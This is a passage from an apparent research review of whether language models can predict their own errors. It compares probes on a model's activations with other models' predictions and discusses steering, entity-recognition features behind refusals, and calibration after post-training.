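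Including the name of the model that had answered improved the predictions only slightly. In a version given only the question, the chosen letter and the model's name, removing the name lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. The predictor had therefore learned mostly patterns that apply to many models, such as how to recognise a wrong answer and which questions models tend to fail.

This finding shows that other models' results are useful, but it is weak evidence against self-knowledge. Seven of the eight separate copies predicted a model other than Qwen3 8B, so they could not have used self-knowledge. The combined predictor also beat the eighth copy, which predicted Qwen3 8B itself, with an AUROC of 0.867 compared with 0.835. But the combined predictor was also built from Qwen3 8B, so it could have used the same private information, and it had trained on about eight times as many examples.

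Like P(IK), the combined predictor did not generalise fully to new kinds of question. After training on MMLU, it ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained predictor. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its ECE to 0.031.

### How agreement can hide self-knowledge

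Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that comparisons like these can miss self-knowledge because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Among the three assistants in their main experiment, pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose that A and B answer the same 100 questions:

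| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 50 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 30 |

Suppose also that a classifier perfectly predicts from B's activations whether B will be right, but has no information about A. If a researcher uses it to predict A's results, it will be correct on 80 of the 100 questions and have an AUROC of 0.79. A classifier that used A's activations and also scored 0.79 would seem to have no advantage, even if all its information were about A.

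Averages over whole subjects leave even less room for self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it with

$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the model's results and the average of other models' results, and $c$ is the highest correlation that random variation in the measurements would allow. For accuracy by subject, the answer was only about 0.04, because the models largely agreed on which subjects were hard.

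The researchers showed each model the exact questions and asked it to predict its own accuracy in each subject. These predictions correlated at 0.43 with its actual accuracy. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly, at 0.62, perhaps partly because averaging cancels out random errors. The other models' actual results had the strongest correlation, at 0.83. A model with perfect self-knowledge could hardly have predicted its accuracy better than an outsider who had those results, so this comparison can't rule out self-knowledge about individual questions.

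### Testing only the questions where models disagree

Ashuach's team looked for self-knowledge where agreement could not hide it. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. The test had four steps:

1. The target model answers every question, and the researchers mark its answers.
2. The target and another model each read the question, and the researchers save their activations at its last token.
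3. The researchers train one classifier on each model's activations to predict whether the target will be right, using all the training questions.
4. They compare the classifiers only on test questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

They avoided training on the disagreements alone because exactly one model answers each of those questions correctly. A classifier trained only on those questions could do well just by detecting when the other model would succeed and predicting the opposite for the target.

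On the full set of questions, a model's own activations gave no clear advantage in predicting its errors. Gemma was the exception on factual questions, but its activations were also usually the best for predicting the other two models' errors, which suggests that they were more informative in general. On the disagreements, a model's own activations did better in all nine combinations of a model and a factual dataset, but they gave no advantage in mathematics.

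Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%. This is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that a model's own activations closed:

$$\frac{S_{\text{own}}-S_{\text{other}}}{1-S_{\text{other}}}$$

If the best other model scored 0.50, a 5% advantage would mean a score of 0.525. A follow-up that added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, gives the raw differences, averaged over each network's layers. On the factual disagreements, they ranged from zero to 0.034. These differences and the reported percentages imply that classifiers using a model's own activations scored only about 0.49 to 0.58 on the disagreements, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 on all questions. The advantage was larger at the best layer, reaching 0.081 for Gemma on TriviaQA, but the scores were still low.

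The models' activations contained some private information about factual answers, but little that these classifiers could use. On the questions where that information would be most valuable, the classifiers' predictions were close to chance.

### Where in the network the advantage appears

For factual questions, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers. It became reliably positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the network and then grew. This fits the idea that early layers mainly process the wording, which any model can do, while later layers retrieve facts that that particular model has learned. If Llama had learned about Idaho's rodeo hall of fame and Gemma had not, the advantage should appear only once Llama began to retrieve the fact.

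On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the advantage stayed near zero at every depth. On the easier school problems of GSM1K, the other model's activations usually gave better predictions, although each pair of models in the main experiment disagreed on only 142 to 216 of these problems. The researchers suggest that the structure of a mathematics problem determines whether a model will solve it, and that other models can detect this structure equally well.

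They also tested how much of the signal came from the topic of a question. They replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns, and trained new classifiers on the model's activations for that sentence. On the factual datasets, these classifiers kept 54% to 75% of the original classifiers' above-chance performance. Much of the signal therefore came from which people, places and things a question mentioned. Some of it could still have been private, because a name familiar to one model may be unfamiliar to another.

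### Possible flaws in the disagreement test

The test can exaggerate how much a model's own activations help. In the invented example, a classifier that perfectly predicted B's correctness from B's activations would have an AUROC of 0 for predicting A's correctness on the 20 disagreements, because B is right on exactly the questions that A gets wrong. A classifier with no information about either model would score 0.5. Part of the measured advantage may therefore come from B's activations lowering the other classifier's score below 0.5, rather than from A's activations helping.

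Despite this flaw, the result implies that at least one of the networks holds private information, because B's activations can mislead the classifier in this way only if they contain information about B's own success. But the size of the advantage isn't a good measure of how much A would gain from consulting its own state.

Ashuach's team consider another objection, that disagreements are unusually hard questions on which a model's own activations might work better for some unrelated reason. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt both classifiers equally, whereas performance fell much more for the one that used the other model's activations. But that classifier should do worse anyway, because the test selects questions that only one of the two models gets right, so predicting one model's success from the other's gives the wrong result.

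A user also can't tell in advance which questions belong in the test, because identifying them requires both models' answers and an answer key. The improvement on these questions does not carry over to a mixed set, where in most cases the other model's activations predicted success about as well as the model's own.

A classifier can find information that the model never uses. Lindsey makes a related point about earlier experiments in which models predicted their own behaviour. On this view, a model's advantage comes from access to the concepts it has learned and does not require awareness of its own processing.

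### Predictions about other behaviour

Results on related tasks are also mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of its answer helps predict what it will do on other inputs. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations helped more for every family of models. This advantage might come partly from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but it also appeared in Gemma 3, which did not reason in writing first.

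In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to predict how often a change to a prompt would change their answer. The reward depended on how close the prediction was to the measured rate, not on human preferences. Training improved the predictions, but Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. The team did find an advantage for self-prediction when they compared Qwen3 8B with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B.

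As with Binder's tests of self-prediction, success at either task need not help a model recognise its errors.

### What models learn when they predict their accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what a model learns from training on its own results. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model predicted its accuracy before answering and could not reason in writing. They measured accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the right option.

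Before training, the models' stated confidence percentages had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. The researchers then adjusted each network and added a small output that gave a confidence figure. After this, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that had not appeared in training. Some of the improvement may come from using a trained output instead of a written percentage.

The confidence figures did not always follow accuracy, however. On unfamiliar topics they more closely followed output consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on one answer. With $M$ options and probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, output consistency is

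$$1-\frac{H}{\ln M},\qquad H=-\sum_{k=1}^{M}p_k\ln p_k$$

The formula gives 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. It does not depend on which option is right.

For Qwen3.5 9B on medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with output consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy, probably because the arithmetic test questions were more similar to the training questions. The medical test covered new topics, such as eye diseases. The arithmetic test contained multiplications by a single digit, and the model had trained on easy additions and harder multiplications.

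Yax and colleagues checked this explanation by testing every model on all the datasets. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic but output consistency on science and medicine. Across individual questions, confidence also moved closer to output consistency as the questions became less similar to the training data. The models learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later, and they learned to follow accuracy only for the training questions and similar ones.

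Because the confidence output sat at the end of the network, where the probabilities of the answers are easy to read, the researchers moved it to the middle and trained the models again. The correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence on science and medicine still followed output consistency more closely than accuracy. On arithmetic, where confidence had followed accuracy more closely, the difference almost disappeared. Information about how much a model's answers vary therefore seems to exist well before it produces one.

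Yax and colleagues call the use of output consistency "first-person" metacognition, because the model uses a property of its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to the judgment of an outsider who learns from examples which topics a model is good at. This would explain why accuracy tracking did not transfer, since a model's skill at multiplication is a poor guide to its knowledge of medicine.

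The study does not fully support the "first-person" label because it did not test whether another model could make the same predictions. If most models give inconsistent answers to the same questions, another model could learn to predict where a given model will be inconsistent. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. Even among mathematics problems that a model solved, those on which its answers were unstable tended to be hard for other models. A model's consistency therefore partly reflects difficulty that many models share.

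### A firmly held wrong answer

Output consistency is a useful guide when a model hesitates over questions it can't answer. It fails when the model is sure of something false. Suppose that a multiple-choice question asks which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and that three models give these probabilities:

| Model | Idaho (right) | Wyoming | Montana | Texas | Accuracy | Output consistency |
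|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Holds a false belief | 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Is unsure | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Confidence based on output consistency would be low for the unsure model and equally high for the other two.

The models in the Yax study made this mistake. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5 9B's confidence was about right when it knew the answer but much too high on many questions where its accuracy was close to zero. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score for guessing among four options, although its real accuracy was often lower because it kept choosing the same wrong option. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* also found that Qwen3 8B gave consistent wrong answers when the researchers varied the wording of mathematics problems. The model solved other problems despite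 giving quite different answers to different versions.

How much this matters depends on how common false beliefs are. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is sure of 75 answers, of which 60 are right, and unsure of 25, of which 10 are right. If it declines whenever it is unsure, it avoids 15 of its 30 errors, and the error rate among its answers falls from 30% to 20%. The other 15 errors have the same high confidence as the 60 right answers, so a stricter threshold can't remove them without removing those right answers too. The model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.68, which would look moderately useful even though half of the errors go undetected.

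Yax and colleagues argue that a model may be unable to detect such errors from its internal signals, because a false belief can produce the same signal as a true one. Training on similar questions can help, but only by teaching the model that it tends to get them wrong.

A knowledgeable second model may be more useful for catching errors than a model's knowledge of itself, because the second model might know the right answer. When the North Carolina team let the predictors see the answers as well as the questions, Qwen2.5 72B recognised Llama 3 70B's errors better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. Qwen also recognised errors in its own answers better than Llama did, at 0.838 against 0.784. The team attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right. In another test, without any extra training, Qwen3 8B was the best of five models at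 judging every model's results, but its lowest score, 0.794, was on its own results.

### No comparison before and after RLHF

The four main studies used different kinds of model, and two of them tested only models that had already gone through post-training.

| Study | Models tested | Compared with another model's predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Base models | Yes |
| *Generalized Correctness Models* | Instruction-tuned models | Yes |
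| Ashuach and colleagues | Instruction-tuned models | Yes |
| Yax and colleagues | Two base models and eight post-trained models | No |

No published study appears to have tested whether RLHF changes a model's advantage over other models in predicting its own errors. The advantage was small in both Kadavath's base models and the later assistants, but the models and questions differed too much for a comparison to show RLHF's effect.

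The Yax study includes the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 9B, but it does not compare the two versions of either model. Differences in knowledge would complicate such a comparison. On the medical test, for example, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 45% accuracy before post-training and 58% after.

Comparing a released base model with its post-trained version also can't isolate the effect of RLHF from the rest of post-training. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, notes that Meta, for example, does not release the versions in between. Base models don't reliably follow chat formats, so a test that asks for a written confidence figure may measure how well a model follows instructions.

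An open model with saved stages, such as Tülu 3, would avoid the first problem. Researchers could record its errors after instruction tuning and again after preference training. At each stage, they could train one classifier to predict those errors from Tülu 3's own activations and another to predict them from an unrelated model's, then compare the two. The other model would have to be unrelated because the two versions of Tülu 3 would probably agree on most questions, which could hide any private information either had. Using activations from the question alone would avoid the problem of format.

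## Signals of difficulty and correctness inside the network

Classifiers can predict a model's errors from its activations, the numbers its network computes while processing a text. The classifiers may be detecting how hard a question is, how familiar its subject is, or whether the answer will be right. The model may not use this information when it replies. Researchers have checked what the classifiers respond to, and have altered the activations to see whether the replies change.

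### How a linear probe works

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest kinds of probe, as these classifiers are called:

1. They gave a model a question and saved its activations at the last token, before it had written anything. At each layer of the network these form a vector $h$ of several thousand numbers.
2. They let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong.
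3. They averaged the vectors of all the questions the model got right ($\mu_{\text{right}}$) and of all those it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{wrong}}$). The difference $w=\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ is a direction that points from failure towards success.
4. They scored new questions by how far their vectors lay along this direction, starting from the midpoint $\mu$ between the two averages:

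$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 2) for right answers and (1, −2) for wrong ones. Then $w$ is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 0). A new question at (3.5, 1) differs from the midpoint by (1, 1), so it scores $(1\times3+1\times4)/5=1.4$. The score is positive, so the question looks more like those the model got right. The probe is linear because its score is a weighted sum of the activations.

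A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information related to correctness, but not that the model uses it. For example, the activations probably also reflect the question's length, and a probe could detect that length even if it never affected the answer. Researchers also train the probe on labels that mark which activations went with errors, and the model may never have been taught this.

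Researchers test whether a direction affects a model's replies by adding it to the activations or removing it, a method called steering. If the replies change, the direction can influence them at the strength applied, but it may still play little part when the model runs normally.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict how hard a problem is. The difficulty ratings came from people's results for problems from the AMC (an American mathematics competition) and Codeforces (a programming site), and from language models' results for GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems).

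The best probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ratings for AMC, 0.81 for Codeforces and 0.58 for GSM8K. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for other models. However, the ratings from people and from models covered different problems. GSM8K problems may differ less in difficulty, which would lower the correlation whoever supplied the ratings.

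Probes on a base model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave a correlation of 0.84 on AMC problems, most of which the model presumably could not solve. Much of what the probes detect must therefore be apparent from the text of the problem, so the correlation is weak evidence that a model has information about its own limits.

Steering one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, towards the "easy" end of the direction raised its accuracy on a mathematics test and made its answers shorter, while steering it towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy. On one problem, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it ran out of space, but when steered towards "easy" it wrote some code and reached the right answer. The experiment did not measure whether the model expressed more doubt about problems it represented as hard.

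Lugoloobi and Russell also trained this model with reinforcement learning and fitted new probes after every step. The model's accuracy rose from 64.7% to 76.2%. The probes for human-rated difficulty held steady or improved, while those for model-derived difficulty got worse, by up to half in the early and middle layers. After adjusting for the general trend over training, the model was more accurate at steps where the probes predicted human-rated difficulty better.

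The training used a correctness reward, so it bears on RLHF only by analogy. It shows that reinforcement learning can change what a probe can detect. It is unknown whether a reward based on human preferences would strengthen or weaken the same signals. The main result also comes from one training run on one model.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado's team predicted each model's own success instead of a general difficulty rating. They fitted their probe to trivia questions and applied it unchanged to other subjects. For comparison they trained an "assessor", a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. They also asked each model to state its confidence. These are the average AUROCs for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

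| Questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessor was slightly better on trivia, but the probe was better on most of the new subjects. The team conclude that the assessor had learned patterns specific to trivia, whereas the probe had detected a signal of the model's own competence. However, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 on simple sums, above its probe's 0.84, and nothing predicted success on GSM8K much better than chance.

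This is good evidence that the probe detects more than the topic of a question. It is weaker evidence that the model has private information, because a tool for summarising text may not represent how well known a city is. Another language model would be a stronger comparison. Ashuach and colleagues found that other models' activations usually predicted a model's success about as well as its own did, except on factual questions where the models disagreed.

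*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* makes the opposing case with a much weaker external predictor. It trained a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters and very little knowledge to predict which questions Llama 3 8B would get right. The encoder's AUROC was 0.83 on the factual dataset ParaRel and between 0.67 and 0.70 on five others, so a score of 0.7 on these datasets requires no information about the model.

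A probe can use several shortcuts in the datasets to predict whether a model will answer correctly. A model that guesses on a question with two options will be right half the time, so a probe can do well just by recognising the format. It can also recognise topics with much lower success rates than others. Answer keys can be incomplete too. If a key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers count as wrong, and a probe can learn which topics have such keys.

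The researchers then split ParaRel so that the training and test questions covered different topics. The AUROC of a probe on Llama's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70, and the small encoder's from 0.83 to 0.58, so the probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13. When Llama had to answer in one word, its token probability did better than the probe on the new topics, with an AUROC of 0.73.

The lead of 0.13 probably overestimates how much information is available only to the model. The small encoder mostly lacks information about which names in a question are obscure, which a better-informed outside predictor would have. But both studies found some signal that persists when the topic changes. The model's familiarity with the people and places in a question would explain this, and other researchers have found where models represent that familiarity.

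### How a familiar name switches off "I can't answer"

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched two Gemma 2 models for signs that they recognised a basketball player, film, city or song. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

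Across all four categories, some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One feature responded to "Turquoise Submarine" when it was presented as a Beatles song, but not to "Yellow Submarine". In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly every one of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing the "unknown" feature's direction from the network greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

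The "unknown" feature also affected recall by reducing how much later parts of the network attended to the name, so less information about the player could reach the answer. The effects on refusal were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the team had to make very large changes, about twice the usual size of the activations.

Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in a 2025 article in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not know, and compared this with the basketball player Michael Jordan:

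1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the network recognises the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress both groups.
4. With "can't answer" suppressed, features for sport and for Michael Jordan produce "Basketball". For Michael Batkin nothing suppresses it, so the model apologises and declines.

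Anthropic called it counter-intuitive that the model declines to answer by default. When asked without the chat format which sport Batkin plays, the same model accepted the premise and said he plays pickleball.

This mechanism can fail because the model may recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had partly activated the "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model had no paper to recall, and it then produced a plausible title in the right field. When the researchers asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known colleague, the "known answer" features stayed inactive and the model declined to answer.

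Interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the "known" features made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess, for Batkin. Weakening them made it hesitate about Jordan and eventually decline to name a paper by Karpathy. But strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make it decline the question about Jordan, and most effects required changes far larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

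The default helps users when a name is unfamiliar to the model. It fails when the subject is familiar but the model lacks the relevant facts, because familiarity creates confidence. Koriat's theory predicts much the same failure in people.

### Errors that look like recall

If familiarity drives the signal, probes should miss errors about well-known subjects. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this on 12,293 factual prompts by dividing each model's errors into two kinds. An associated error, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, comes from a real connection in the training text, since Obama lived there for years. An unassociated error is a guess that has little to do with the subject, such as a random city given as the birthplace of someone the model has no information about.

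To tell them apart, the team blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model answers. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they counted the error as associated. They then measured how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
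|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, which require no access to the model, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. Neither page views nor token probability helped detect associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. This is slightly overstated, because an AUROC of 0.69 is still better than chance. Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers also results from how the team selected the errors, although tests on other parts of the network supported the same conclusion.

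Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors, which helps explain why other probes succeeded despite this result. A single probe that matched the best scores in both columns would have an AUROC of about 0.89 on Llama's natural mix of errors, which would hide its weakness on associated errors. For the most popular subjects, however, associated errors were about 29% of errors. People presumably ask about popular subjects more often, so associated errors may be more common in everyday use than in the dataset.

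The same difference limited which questions the model could learn to refuse. The team fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering those it got right. It then refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. That was slightly less than the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for such questions only to 33%.

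### Two answers to the same question

One way to rule out both difficulty and familiarity is to hold the question fixed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with Ouro-RLTT, a model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin gave the model logic puzzles and fitted a probe to the activations from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, using only attempts that had not stated an answer by that point.

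This precaution came from an error in earlier versions of the study, in which the probe read everything up to the line with the final answer. Kirin later found that 56% of the attempts had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one.

In the new test, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probability. But the puzzle's length and number of proof steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.686. Kirin therefore ran a second test on 1,164 harder puzzles. Token probability and six facts about the puzzle together gave an AUROC of 0.681, and the probe gave 0.683. Combining all of these predictors gave 0.734, an improvement that could still be due to chance.

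Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for token probability and the facts about the puzzle. Difficulty can't explain the probe's result, because it is the same for both answers.

A simple classifier that read the words of the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs, so the result still doesn't show that the model had private information. The probe also seems to have detected how early an attempt reached its answer. In a larger group of 237 pairs, it did well when the wrong attempt reached its answer first (76%) but no better than chance in the other pairs (52%). The same test was inconclusive on school mathematics problems and on an earlier version of the model.

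### Whether models act on what their activations contain

Several studies, including *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), argue that models have better information than they use. That paper trained one probe to find the right option and another to find the option the model would choose. The probe for the right option was consistently more accurate than the model itself. But it was trained on correct answers to the same kind of test, so some of its accuracy may come from patterns it learned in training rather than from the model's information.

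*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) made a similar claim, reporting an AUROC of 0.69 for a direction in the activations and 0.58 for token probability. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the earlier claim carries little weight.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (late 2026) also suggests that a model's activations add little information about correctness beyond what its output already provides. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations to output-based signals raised AUROC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were below 0.005, partly because the output-based signals were already almost perfect.

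*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best prediction from the prompt, which was within the noise. The paper argues that the network must contain the decision to decline or make something up, since the model makes that decision itself, but need not represent whether an answer is correct, because that also depends on the world.

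If activations add so little, much of the usable information about errors is already in the token probabilities, and more is lost between those probabilities and the text than between the activations and the probabilities. This fits the HotpotQA experiment with a correctness reward, where the model's token probabilities predicted errors much better than its stated confidence did. Similarly, Ferrando's models still leaned towards "Yes" when asked whether they were sure they knew an unknown name, and changing the recognition features shifted that answer only slightly.

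Better evidence that models act on the signal comes from cases where they decline to answer. In Moreno Cencerrado's tests, some models wrote "I don't know" without being invited to. They did this mainly on questions with the lowest probe scores, and gave wrong answers to many questions with scores only somewhat higher. The models may therefore use the signal but have too low a score threshold for declining.

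An outside program can apply a stricter threshold. When Kirin accepted only the 70% of answers that a probe rated highest, 92.6% were correct, compared with 88.4% when it selected answers by simpler features such as length and token probability. This probe read the reasoning almost to the end. The earlier probe, which worked without an answer, added no measurable benefit when Kirin already used the level of agreement among several finished answers.

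Getting the model itself to use the signal was harder. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, gave extra passes through the network to puzzles that a probe marked as hard, and trained a small add-on to link one direction to correct answers. None reliably improved the answers, although the experiments were small. Kirin's best guess is that nothing in training had connected these signals to results, so later training would have to do so.

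### What post-training changes

The recognition features provide the best evidence on whether post-training creates a signal or only teaches the model to express it. Ferrando's team found them with autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. The base model already distinguished known names from unknown ones, and post-training seems to have taught the model to use this distinction when refusing to answer. Gemma 2's developers included examples of refusals in its fine-tuning data, so supervised training could have taught this without any training on human preferences.

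Lugoloobi and Russell's results allow another comparison, between base models and their post-trained versions. The figures are the correlations between each model's best probe and human-rated difficulty:

| Model | Mathematics, base | Mathematics, post-trained | Programming, base | Programming, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.624 | 0.757 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.868 | 0.874 | 0.649 | 0.811 |
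| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.838 | 0.847 | 0.561 | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.874 | 0.880 | 0.646 | 0.698 |

Post-training left the difficulty signal almost unchanged in mathematics and made it easier to read in programming. The gain in programming may partly reflect the format, because the probes read the tokens that follow a chat prompt, and base models have had less training on these. The difficulty ratings also describe how hard the problems are for people, not which ones each model would fail.

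None of these comparisons separates preference training from the rest of post-training. A direct test would be to fit a probe to a model before preference training and apply it unchanged afterwards. If the probe picked out errors just as well but the model declined to answer less often, preference training would have changed how the model expresses the signal but not the signal itself.

Kirin ran a version of this test across several stages of the Ouro model, although the last stage used reinforcement learning other than RLHF. Probes that ranked finished answers by quality worked almost as well on the earlier stages as probes trained on those stages. But in a small test with 16 questions, such probes did no better than chance at predicting which of the model's own answers were correct.
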